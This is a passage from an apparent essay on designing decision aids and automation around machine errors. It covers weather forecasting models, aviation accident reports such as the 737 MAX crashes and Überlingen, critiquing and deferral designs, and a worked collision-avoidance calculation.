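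The case for adding a second forecasting model depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. Out of every 100 heat records in 2022, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast missed at least 52 of the same records. For HRES and GraphCast, the miss rates alone allow an overlap of anywhere from 17 to 47. A service that issued a warning whenever either HRES or GraphCast forecast a heat record would therefore have missed 17 to 47 of every 100 records and raised 99 to 129 false alarms. If the true figures are near the high end of both ranges, adding GraphCast would have caught very few extra records and mostly added false alarms. The value of a second model depends on where in those ranges the results fall, which can't be determined from its accuracy alone.

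Learned ensembles can indicate extreme heat that a physics-based ensemble misses, as they did in the European heatwave of July 2022. Wessel and colleagues examined forecasts for London at noon on 19 July, made 36 and 12 hours ahead. Both times, every member of the physics-based ensemble was too cool, but the learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave a substantial chance of heat close to what occurred. A forecaster who saw both kinds of forecast would have had a reason to doubt the physics-based range. In Brussels, the learned models' early forecasts were too hot and their later ones were more accurate, while the physics-based ensemble stayed too cool throughout.

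If a centre averages its forecasts into a single number, it will tend to reduce the ordinary error but smooth away the extremes, for the same reason that a model trained on squared error does. If it keeps them separate, forecasters can see when a few forecasts show record heat and look into why.

Combining learned and physics-based models does not make their errors fully independent. Most learned models still take their starting conditions from the physics-based system, so if that system's estimate of the current atmosphere is wrong, both kinds of model start with the same error.

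## Accident reports: aviation automation that failed unlike a pilot

A wrong starting value can mislead a machine that controls an aircraft as easily as one that forecasts the weather. After a crash, investigators use the flight recorders to work out what the sensors measured, what the machines did and what the crew said. Forecast scores provide no such record, and they don't show what was on a person's screen or how long that person had to react.

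Much cockpit automation moves the controls itself, so it isn't strictly a decision aid. When it makes a mistake, pilots have to notice what it has done and undo it, which is harder than rejecting a suggestion.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: engines idling at 2,000 feet

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

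The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, was designed to idle the engines for landing when the aircraft was below 27 feet with the flaps out. It took its height from the left-hand radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground, and switched to the right-hand one only if the left one reported a fault. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and marked it as valid, so the autothrottle idled the engines as the aircraft left 2,000 feet. Meanwhile the autopilot, which was using the correct height from the right-hand altimeter, kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on its path to the runway.

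The crew had some clues. Landing-gear warnings had sounded several times for no apparent reason, and the captain's display had shown a height of −8 feet. The captain said "radio altimeter" after one of the warnings. Later a third pilot, aboard as safety pilot for a training flight, said that the altimeter had failed, and the captain agreed. But nothing in their manuals or training connected the left altimeter to the autothrottle. The first officer was flying with the right-hand autopilot and altimeter, which both worked, so the crew had little reason to expect trouble.

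They had about 100 seconds between leaving 2,000 feet and the stall warning.

| Seconds after leaving 2,000 feet | What the crew could see |
|---|---|
| 2 | The word "RETARD" replaces the normal autothrottle mode on both main displays |
| 60 | The thrust levers stay at idle after the crew extends the flaps fully, when they should move forward |
| 75 | The speed drops below the 144 knots the crew had selected |
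| 85 | The nose rises higher than is normal on an approach |
| 90 | The box around the speed figure turns amber and flashes |
| 100 | The control column shakes to warn of a stall |

For the first 75 seconds, idle thrust looked right because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the usual path, and the crew had to lose both height and speed. After that, they needed to notice that the thrust levers had not moved, but all three pilots were busy with the landing checklist, which they should have finished earlier.

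The stall warning sounded at 460 feet, and the thrust levers moved forward almost at once, probably because the first officer pushed them. Then the captain took over, and the autothrottle, still in its landing mode, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew didn't apply full thrust until nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled at 400 to 450 feet, and a stalled 737 needs 500 to 800 feet to recover.

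A pilot working the throttle by hand would have been very unlikely to idle the engines because one instrument showed the aircraft below ground. Even on the runway, a correct reading is never below −6 feet. In that sense a more human-like autothrottle would have prevented the crash, but one that simply compared the two altimeters very probably would have too. Boeing had been fitting new aircraft with software that did this since 2006. It allowed the landing mode only if the two heights were within 20 feet of each other. The software didn't work on about 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, and no authority made it compulsory on the others. Tests after the accident also showed that it couldn't always stop the landing mode from engaging when it shouldn't.

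Telling pilots about the problem might also have helped. In 2004 Boeing added a warning to a guide that crews consult before departure, telling them not to use the associated autothrottle for the approach if a radio altimeter is broken. The Dutch Safety Board thinks Boeing should have told pilots about the danger in flight too. Boeing answered that an in-flight checklist has to start from a fault the crew can readily identify, and this one set off no fault warning. That objection is reasonable in general, but this captain had identified the fault. One sentence in his manual about what the left altimeter controlled might have been enough.

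The Board also asked Boeing and the regulators to consider an audible low-speed warning. This seems the most robust remedy, because it would work whatever caused the loss of speed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the pilot Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added a system called MCAS to counteract this. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators, the original version activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted, and a sensor showed too large an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It then adjusted the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

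Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On the first flight the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and on the second about 59 degrees higher.

The faulty sensor also set off other warnings. On both flights the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the crew got alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. A summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' report on Lion Air, describes MCAS as "undisclosed". FLYING, an aviation magazine, reports that Boeing left MCAS out of pilots' training because it assumed they would see a malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar problem.

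When Boeing assessed how dangerous an unintended activation would be, it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls, trim away the extra force at once, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. It therefore rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepted this approach, and its guidance contained similar assumptions. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that the guidance allowed pilots three seconds to respond, and that the Lion Air crew took longer.

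The rating mattered because it determined how much protection the design needed. Boeing checked the rating with pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the tail. It left out the sensor failure and the shaking control column and speed and altitude alerts that came with it. The simulator pilots therefore had one clear problem to deal with instead of the several that the crews in flight faced at once.

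The trim also behaved differently from the failure Boeing expected pilots to recognise, which was *continuous* nose-down movement. MCAS ran for up to ten seconds, stopped when the pilots countered it, and then started again. On Lion Air 610 this happened more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew didn't fully counter the last few.

This is a serious problem for the argument that people cope better with familiar failures. Boeing relied on that argument, but the failure was familiar only as an engineer might describe it ("the tail moves when it shouldn't") and looked quite different to the pilots.

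Pilots could still recover from it. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault. After several activations they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and they switched off the electric trim. When the captain switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the same switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

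A more human-like system might have helped, because a co-pilot who kept pushing the nose down while the captain pulled it up would presumably stop after the second or third time, or at least explain why. But designers could get this behaviour without imitating a co-pilot, either by making MCAS stop once the pilots had repeatedly overruled it or by having it compare the two sensors. Telling pilots about the system would also have helped, though probably less reliably, since they would still have had to identify the right problem among the other warnings.

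### What changed after the MAX crashes

By the time the NTSB published its report, Boeing had developed an MCAS update with what the NTSB calls "additional layers of protection" and was revising its procedures and training. The NTSB was more concerned about the certification process, because Boeing used the same assumptions on all its models and regulators were still using the process to approve new designs.

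The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. According to FLYING's summary, the NTSB wanted safety assessments to consider every alert that a failure might set off and how the alerts together affect the pilots' response. It also wanted the FAA to develop better tools for judging how people will cope with a design. In effect, the NTSB wanted manufacturers to test how pilots respond to the whole failure instead of assuming that they would handle it. The recommendations don't by themselves show that certification changed.

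Boeing had relied on pilots in much the same way before the Amsterdam crash. In 2004 a Boeing safety board discussed two flights on which the autothrottle had gone into landing mode too early, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board decided this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. In the formula for undetected errors, Boeing was treating the detection rate as close to 100%, although trained people in laboratory experiments have often done worse.

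### Überlingen: two sets of orders

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, puts the death toll at 71.

Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects nearby traffic and orders crews to climb or descend when a collision threatens. It had accurate data and gave sound orders, telling the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. But according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev crew to descend at almost the same moment, and they did so when he repeated the instruction. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended, and they collided about half a minute later.

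Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller's plan put the Tupolev below the Boeing, and the TCAS plan put it above. The danger came from mixing the two, and nobody had clearly settled which should take priority. James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012) that under US rules, pilots were to follow TCAS, while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules did not address the question. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* differs slightly, reporting that the BFU found the ICAO rules ambiguous and that national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently.

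There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people received correct TCAS orders and a trainee controller contradicted one of them. Albright says the pilots saw each other and the aircraft missed by 35 feet.

The BFU concluded that once TCAS gives an order, crews must follow it. A passage from its report, reproduced on a pilots' forum as *Investigation Report May 2004*, says that checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to get out of the way, and that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide comply with it.

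This reverses the usual advice to check what a machine recommends. The quality of a flight planner's route doesn't depend on what other pilots do, but a TCAS order to climb is safe partly because the other aircraft is descending. A crew that uses its own judgement, even good judgement, becomes unpredictable to the other crew.

If TCAS had reasoned more like a controller, the Tupolev crew might have been more willing to listen to it, but they would still have received opposite instructions from TCAS and the controller. A clear rule about which to obey, practised by every crew, would have helped more.

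Even that doesn't always work. A summary of a Swiss investigation, which Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum, describes a near-collision close to Bern in June 2011. One crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### The Airbus A320 in October 2025: no time to step in

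On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising through smooth air from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, says that the drop lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened as control was switching between two of the aircraft's flight-control computers.

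AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026) reports that JetBlue traced the fault to one of the computers that move the elevators (the surfaces that raise and lower the nose) and replaced that computer. On 28 November Airbus announced that this type of computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move hard enough to overstress the aircraft's structure.

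The same day, the European regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, allowing only up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The correction therefore reached the whole fleet about a month after an event in which nobody was seriously hurt. By contrast, the altimeter comparison for the 737 was still optional when one crashed at Amsterdam.

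The latest findings are in the NTSB's preliminary report of 29 January 2026. According to AeroInside's summary, the report records minor injuries to 18 passengers and four cabin crew and an altitude loss of about 100 feet, but gives no cause. The solar flare explanation therefore rests on Airbus's own investigation.

Neither a more human-like computer nor a better alert would have made a difference here. The pilots had no warning of the fault, no reason to expect it and no time to diagnose it. The autopilot, another piece of automation, limited the damage, and the remedy was to take the vulnerable software out of service.

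### How much was the pilots' fault?

Turkish Airlines required its captains to abandon a landing in poor visibility if the aircraft wasn't fully prepared at 1,000 feet. When the Amsterdam flight reached that height, its flaps were not fully out, its speed was too high, its engines were idling and the crew had not finished the checklist. If the captain had abandoned the landing then, the false altimeter reading would probably have caused no harm.

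In *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951*, Albright objects that the Dutch investigators treated the crew almost as bystanders. That seems unfair, since the report criticises the crew's monitoring, their decision to continue and their response to the stall warning. Others think the report was too lenient towards Boeing. Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* relays a *New York Times* article about unpublished reports in which experts blamed the company's "risky design choices and faulty safety assessments".

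There is a similar dispute about the MAX. According to Koenig and Krisher in *Safety board*, Boeing held that pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and use an existing procedure. In *Case Study Lion Air 610* (2019), Albright worries that blaming the design will distract from the need for better training.

The earlier Lion Air crew is good evidence for the pilot-error view that crews could have prevented these crashes, but a designer needs to know how many ordinary crews will cope. By that measure, relying on pilots was much more defensible for the Boeing autothrottle than for MCAS, though it still failed in the end. The autothrottle had gone into landing mode too early on two recent flights of the same Turkish aircraft, and both crews thought so little of it that they didn't report it. Of the three crews known from these investigations to have faced the MCAS fault,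 only one landed safely.

### Accidents without a denominator

Investigators choose their cases because something went wrong, so four accident reports can't show how often these systems fail. Counting failures is hard even with the manufacturer's records. Boeing 737 models in the same family as the Turkish aircraft flew about 44 million hours between 1999 and 2008, and pilots reported seven cases in which a false height reading put the autothrottle into landing mode, or about one every six million hours.

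But the flight recorder from the crash held only 25 hours of data, and even those included two earlier cases that nobody had reported. Other data from the aircraft's previous 1,143 flights showed 148 false heights, most of which were not recorded in the maintenance log. The fleet's reports miss many events, and an aircraft with a persistent fault isn't typical of the fleet, so the true rate could be almost anywhere between the reported rate and this aircraft's rate. The Dutch Safety Board also points out that this fault matters only during the approach, so dividing by all flying hours understates the risk.

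Hindsight distorts the evidence too. The Board warns that once people know a flight ended badly, they quickly find "bad" decisions that led to it. It was talking about crews, but the same applies to engineers. Boeing was receiving about 400,000 technical reports a year. In 2008, 15 of them described a radio altimeter fault that affected the automatic flight system, and in two of those the autothrottle had gone into landing mode. Those two reports would have been much harder to pick out before the Amsterdam crash than after it, although the Board thinks Boeing knew enough from the earlier cases to have warned pilots.

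Accidents that automation prevents are even harder to count. In January 2022, a JetBlue A320 was taking off from a Colorado airport while a small King Air approached. According to Newsday, the pilots told investigators that they never saw the other aircraft, but they turned right to avoid traffic that their collision-avoidance system had detected. The two aircraft were then about 2.6 miles apart. The JetBlue aircraft's tail had also struck the runway, and the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* classes the damage as substantial, though none of the 108 people on board was hurt.

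The system clearly gave the pilots information they didn't have, but without it they might still have seen the King Air in time, or the King Air might have turned away. Any total for accidents prevented requires a guess like this for every case, whereas the deaths at Amsterdam, at Überlingen and on the two MAX flights are documented.

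## Designs built around the machine's own errors

The altimeter comparison that Boeing added to newer 737s targeted one known failure without making the autothrottle reason more like a pilot. Designers of decision aids can also change when the user sees the advice and which cases the aid answers.

### Letting the user decide first

DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes a critiquing system as a program that takes in a problem and the user's partial or finished solution, and returns a critique of that solution. No version of the flight planner worked this way. A critiquing flight planner would let the pilot draw a route and respond only if it found a fault, such as a leg too close to a developing storm. The pilot would then have their own answer before the machine could influence it.

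Smith, who worked on the flight planner, also helped test critiquing in blood laboratories. Before a transfusion, technologists look for antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack the donated cells. They mix the patient's serum with several samples of red cells and use the pattern of reactions to rule out antibodies. A critiquing program can warn technologists as soon as they rule out an antibody that the reactions don't exclude.

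Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who had a critiquing program with others who had no support. Over four cases, those with the program misdiagnosed less often (p < 0.000005). Critiquing helped, but a program that did the analysis itself might have helped too.

A second study, *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020; first published in 1996), tested that alternative with 32 certified technologists. The computer either completed parts of the analysis on request or monitored the technologists' own analysis and pointed out their mistakes. Having the computer complete parts of the analysis led to 29% more errors than having it point out mistakes. The 29% is a rough figure because this was a pilot study, but the study compared two ways of using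 a computer, rather than using a computer with not using one.

DRDC Valcartier adds that a critiquing system can work with limited knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technologist working alone gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, and that the program's rules cover only half of those mistakes. The program flags those ten, and the technologist corrects eight. It also wrongly flags a few correct answers, and the technologist changes one of them to a wrong answer. That leaves 13 wrong cases instead of 20. The program has no effect on the ten mistakes outside its rules. If it solved the cases itself, the technologist would start some of them from a wrong answer.

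This assumes that people work as carefully with the program as without it. If they treat its silence as approval and make ten more mistakes that its rules don't cover, the total rises to 23, more than they would make alone. This is a real possibility, because Skitka's students missed more events when their aid was silent.

People may also become less careful over time. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025; not the weather researcher), a thesis on decision aids, describes an experiment in which 47 people guessed the professions of 50 people from short biographies with an AI system's help. Some did all 50 in one sitting, while others did them in ten short sessions with breaks of at least an hour. Both groups followed wrong advice more often as they went on, so tiredness from one long session can't be the whole explanation. However, the system gave recommendations,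 and people who have to answer first may stay more alert.

Critiquing takes time because the user has to do the whole task. According to Zhang, experiments that withheld advice until people had entered their own answer reduced overreliance, but people disliked the arrangement. *Beyond Recommendations* suggests this is probably because they get no help while working on that first answer. Still, some of the pilots in that study proposed the idea themselves. One compared it to a captain who doesn't name his preferred airport until the first officer has spoken, because a first officer who hears the captain's choice tends to agree with it.

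The user also has to be able to judge the objection. In another of Zhang's experiments, 200 people did the biography task and relied on the system less appropriately when decisions were harder. Explanations of what had influenced the system's answer reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but tended to increase it when they were hardest. A critique that points to one broken rule is probably easier to check than a rival answer, but it won't help much if the user doesn't understand the rule.

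### Helping pilots before they need a decision

When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport to divert to. *Beyond Recommendations* tested four versions of an aid for this choice with 32 professional pilots, eight per version, in an Airbus A320 simulator.

All four versions listed nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel. The basic version showed only this list, and only after an emergency had begun. The recommending version also appeared only then, but ranked the airports and recommended up to three. A third version, which the researchers call continuous support, was on the screen throughout the flight. It marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red and never recommended an airport. The fourth version marked possible problems in the same way in normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency.

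In the most revealing scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The aid recommended Hanover, which is close and has good ground connections to Hamburg. But the aid had no data on traffic, and Hanover was filling up because every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| List only | 1 of 8 |
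| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The first two rows differ significantly (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). Zhang's thesis also concludes that pilots with hints were more likely to think beyond the aid's limits than pilots with recommendations alone, but the numbers are too small to show that. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six against three would have a probability of about 0.3, and one at least as uneven as six against four about 0.6 (Fisher's exact test). The experiment is therefore better evidence that recommendations did harm in this case than that hints reduced the harm.

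The pilots' comments support the explanation, though. Three of the eight pilots with the recommending version set its suggestions aside and worked out their own options. Only two of the eight thought of the traffic, and both were among those three.

The hints also had a failure mode. The aid marked the runways at Berlin and some other airports in red because they were slightly wet, which the pilots considered harmless. Pilots with the plain list mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all. Many of those with the coloured versions found the red hard to ignore, even though they knew the wetness didn't matter, and some began to favour Hanover. Designers still have to decide what to mark with a warning colour, even when the aid makes no recommendation.

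Another scenario shows how hard it can be to find out what experts would do. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the aid recommended Casablanca. Four professional pilots had told the researchers that they would fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected pilots to resist the recommendation. But 31 of the 32 pilots in the simulator chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer. They included seven of the eight who had only the list. A program built from what the first four pilots said would have recommended an airport that almost nobody chose under pressure.

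Continuous support helps only if the emergency resembles what the pilots have prepared for. It was most useful in the heart attack scenario, because many pilots had already picked an airport for an urgent landing. When an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, they spent several minutes dealing with it, and by then the aircraft had moved. When Hamburg airport closed, they had prepared for an urgent landing but needed a convenient airport near their destination.

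The aid's simplest feature, putting so much information in one place, was also its most popular. 30 of the 32 pilots mentioned it when asked about the aid's value. Pilots now collect this information from several sources, and at some airlines they fill in a similar table by hand. A designer can provide such a table without the machine making any judgement that could be wrong.

### Saying what a recommendation leaves out

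The researchers had told all the pilots that the aid ignored anything not shown in its table. Traffic wasn't in the table, and six of the eight pilots with recommendations still missed it. As with Skitka's general warnings, knowing that the aid had gaps wasn't enough, because a pilot had to notice that the table had no column for traffic. A note beside the recommendation saying "does not include flights diverted from Hamburg" would test this remedy much better, but the experiment didn't include one.

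The interviews suggest that such notes would answer the questions pilots have. Seventeen pilots wanted to know exactly what the aid took into account, for instance whether the flying time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why the aid had recommended a particular airport. One pilot suggested an empty column where users could add factors the designers had left out, which would cover some of the gaps the designers didn't foresee and so couldn't list.

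Giving users more control can make advice from a decision aid less useful. The aid let pilots edit the criteria behind its recommendations. Some pilots whose preferred airport wasn't on the list relaxed the criteria until it appeared, then took this as confirmation. By then the recommendation largely reflected the pilot's own view, so it was worth very little as a second opinion. The most useful thing the feature did was probably to make one pilot reconsider, when he couldn't get his airport onto the list however he changed the criteria.

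### Withholding advice and handing cases over

An aid can also give no advice when it is likely to be wrong. The simplest rule is abstention, in which the aid stays silent whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, say 80%. This ignores how well the user would do. If the aid has a 70% chance of being right and the user 60%, abstaining passes the case to the weaker party. A deferral rule compares the two:

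hand the case over if L × (h − m) > k

Here h is the user's chance of being right on this case, m is the aid's, L is the harm from a wrong answer, and k is the cost of the user's time. Designers can estimate h and m by training a model on past cases for which they know the user's answer, the aid's answer and the outcome.

The weak point is m, because the rule can use only the aid's own estimate of it. The following example uses invented numbers. It does not count the user's time and assumes the user follows all of the aid's advice.

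| Kind of case | Cases | Aid's stated confidence | Aid's errors | User's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 95% | 10 | 90 |
| Hard, and the aid's confidence drops | 50 | 60% | 20 | 8 |
| Hard, but the aid's confidence stays high | 50 | 95% | 35 | 8 |

The aid alone makes 65 errors and the user alone makes 106. The deferral rule hands the cases in the middle row to the user, which reduces the total to 53. Handing over the last row as well would reduce it to 26, but the rule doesn't do this because the aid's stated confidence there is the same as in ordinary cases. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that catches the last row also hands over all the ordinary cases, and the user gets 90 of those wrong.

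A standard calibration check would not reveal the problem, because the aid's confidence is accurate on average but badly wrong in one group of cases. Statisticians call an aid calibrated if it is right in 95% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence. This one is right in 905 of 950 such cases, or almost exactly 95%. Zhang reports that showing people a system's uncertainty has repeatedly helped them decide when to rely on it, but that accurate confidence figures are hard to produce because AI systems are often wrong with high confidence. The flight planner's route between the Texas storms would have been an error of this kind.

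If designers know the conditions for a failure, they can write a rule that applies regardless of the aid's confidence, such as "give no route that passes between two growing storms". Suppose this rule catches 40 of the 50 cases in the last row and also withholds good advice in 90 ordinary cases. Total errors fall from 53 to about 39, but the user has to solve 130 more cases alone. The ordinary deferral rule is useful for weaknesses that show up in the aid's confidence, but someone has to study the aid's past errors to address those that don't.

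Another drawback of handing cases over is that the user gets the hardest ones without help. Bainbridge makes a similar complaint about automation that leaves operators with whatever the designers couldn't automate. If users handle few cases, their skill may fade, which would make the estimate of h from last year's records too high. Users may also assume that any advice the aid does give is safe. Zhang cautions more generally that methods for predicting when a person needs advice are themselves inferences and can be wrong.

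Designers can sometimes choose which kind of error the machine makes. *Beyond Recommendations* describes a system by Lindvall and colleagues that guides pathologists to parts of an image that might contain a tumour, without classifying them. The designers set it to miss as few tumours as possible rather than to maximise overall accuracy. This produces more false alarms, which take time to check, but a pathologist can recognise a false alarm by looking at the region, whereas nobody would look at a region the system had skipped. If none of the suggested regions contains cancer, the pathologist can be fairly sure that the rest of the image doesn't either.

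### Using a second machine as a check

A person who has to check thousands of answers will tire, so a designer might give the job to another machine and involve a person only when the two disagree. If both machines answer yes-or-no questions and have the same error rate e, the conversion between correlation and error overlap gives a simple result:

share of the first machine's errors that the second exposes = (1 − e) × (1 − ρ)

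where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With an error rate of 5%, the second machine exposes 95% of the first one's errors if their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.60, the figure that *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found for two language models, it exposes 38%.

In 1,000 answers, the first machine makes 50 errors. At that correlation, the two machines disagree on 38 answers, and the first machine is wrong on 19 of them. The machines agree on the other 31 errors, so those go undetected. About one in 31 of the answers they agree on is wrong, compared with about one in 360 if the errors were independent.

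The correlation between people's errors and a model's has been close to 0.4 in several experiments. At the same error rate, a person would expose 57% of the model's errors, 1.5 times as many as a second model would. But this assumes that the person works out every answer without looking at the model's, and few people would do that for 1,000 answers.

A second machine is most useful if it differs from the first in whatever causes the failure. Comparing altimeters works well against a broken sensor because two sensors seldom break in the same way at once. A second autothrottle connected to the same broken altimeter would have made the same error as the first. Weather centres that run learned models beside physics-based ones use different methods, but often the same starting data. Another option is a checker built for one machine's known mistakes, like the filters that Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick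 and D'Antoni made for language models. Such a checker needs replacing when the machine changes.

### Computing the rules instead of copying them

Designers can also have a computer work out the best action without experts' rules, from a description of what can happen and how bad each outcome is. Collision avoidance suits this approach because a few numbers describe the situation and everyone agrees on the worst outcome. A toy version of the problem is small enough to solve by hand.

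Suppose two aircraft will pass each other in 20 seconds. The system decides whether to issue an alert now and decides again in ten seconds. The state is the time left and the difference in height, counted in levels, and the aircraft collide if they pass at the same level. Over ten seconds without an alert, the height of one aircraft relative to the other has a 50% chance of staying the same, a 25% chance of rising one level and a 25% chance of falling one level. With an alert, the gap has a 75% chance of growing by one level and otherwise stays the same, because crews sometimes react late. The penalty is 100 points for a collision and 10 for an alert, because needless alerts disrupt flights and make crews more likely to ignore later ones.

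The computer starts at the end and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming. For each state it calculates

cost of a state = the lowest, over the possible actions, of (cost of the action + average cost of the states it may lead to)

With ten seconds left and the aircraft at the same level, doing nothing leads to a collision half the time, for an expected penalty of 50 points. An alert carries a 10-point penalty and a 25% chance of a collision, for an expected penalty of 35 points, so the system should alert. The system then uses the expected penalties at ten seconds to calculate those at 20 seconds.

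| Time left | Height difference | Cost without an alert | Cost with an alert | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Same level | 50 | 35 | Alert |
| 10 seconds | One level | 25 | 10 | Alert |
| 20 seconds | Same level | 22.5 | 26.25 | Wait |
| 20 seconds | One level | 13.75 | 12.5 | Alert |

At 20 seconds, the system alerts when the aircraft are one level apart but waits when they are at the same level, where the danger is greater. No expert would write that rule, but it follows from the assumptions. When the aircraft are at the same level, a drift in either direction opens a gap, so waiting has an even chance of helping. An early alert improves on that by too little to justify its 10-point penalty.

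The rules also depend heavily on the penalties that people choose. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points instead of 100, the system alerts at the same level with 20 seconds left. This adds an alert but halves the risk of a collision from that point, from 12.5% to 6.25%.

The calculation can't reveal mistakes in its assumptions. If crews respond to an alert half the time instead of three-quarters of the time, two alerts leave a 25% risk, four times what the designers calculated. The toy model also doesn't allow for a crew doing the opposite of an alert's instruction, as one did at Überlingen.

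Engineers can look for such failures by testing the rules in a separate simulator that includes what the calculation left out, such as slow crews, contradictory orders from a controller and wrong altitude readings. They look for shared conditions among the simulated collisions, correct the probabilities or costs and compute the rules again. Then they have to rerun the earlier tests, because a change that prevents one kind of collision may cause another kind or many needless alerts.

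Random testing is slow at finding rare failures. If one encounter in 100,000 ends in a collision, engineers need about 300,000 simulated encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They can speed this up by steering the search towards situations that have already produced near misses. The search still reveals ways the system can fail, but engineers can't use it to estimate how often failures will happen unless they correct for the steering. The search also can't find a failure that depends on something the simulator leaves out.

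### Where familiarity still helps

A designer who computes the rules can still require them to make sense to a pilot. In the toy example, the designer could insist that if the system alerts at one height difference, it also alerts at any smaller one. By the system's measure, this raises the penalty for being at the same height with 20 seconds left from 22.5 to 26.25 points. The designer can then judge whether a more understandable rule is worth the higher penalty. It may well be, because the calculation assumes that crews respond to three alerts in four, and crews who have seen an alert come and go for no apparent reason may respond to fewer.

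People also seem to judge familiar advice faster. In the heart attack scenario, pilots who had received hints during the flight and then a recommendation decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots who received only the recommendation. Many of them had already settled on Casablanca for an urgent landing, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. This is weak evidence (p = 0.073, with a 95% confidence interval from six seconds slower to 170 seconds faster), but it fits the finding that air traffic controllers responded faster to their own past solutions.

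The advice given to the controllers was familiar because it copied them. The diversion aid didn't copy its users, and it scored airports with the same formula whether or not the pilots had prepared. Pilots found its recommendation familiar because the hints had helped them form a view before they saw it. This seems the safer way to get the benefit of familiar advice, since a pilot who has prepared a different plan will notice the conflict. Some risk remains because the hints and the recommendation draw on the same data, and both leave out traffic.

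Zhang agrees with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman that designers should resist replicating human abilities. Yet Zhang's preferred design follows how pilots work quite closely. Many airlines train crews to go through the facts, the options, and the risks and benefits before they decide, and the design offers hints that support those early steps. Like the military planning aid Weasel, it suits how people work without copying their judgement.

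The strongest reason to keep some imitation may be that people who never see the system's display still have to predict what it will do. Two aircraft crews with collision-avoidance systems can rely on each other to follow a shared rule, so their systems don't need to behave like pilots. A cyclist at a junction has no such agreement with an automated car and can only guess what it will do from experience of human drivers. If the car brakes where no driver would, someone may run into it, even if braking was the right response to what its sensors detected. Designers can meet this need by making the car move as it would with a human driver, without making its calculations resemble a driver's thinking.

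## Oversight and certification: what has to be tested and watched

A self-driving car that drives like a person could in principle take a driving test. Examiners license people after watching them drive briefly, and it might seem fair to certify a machine that does a person's job in the same way, especially if it was built to imitate people.

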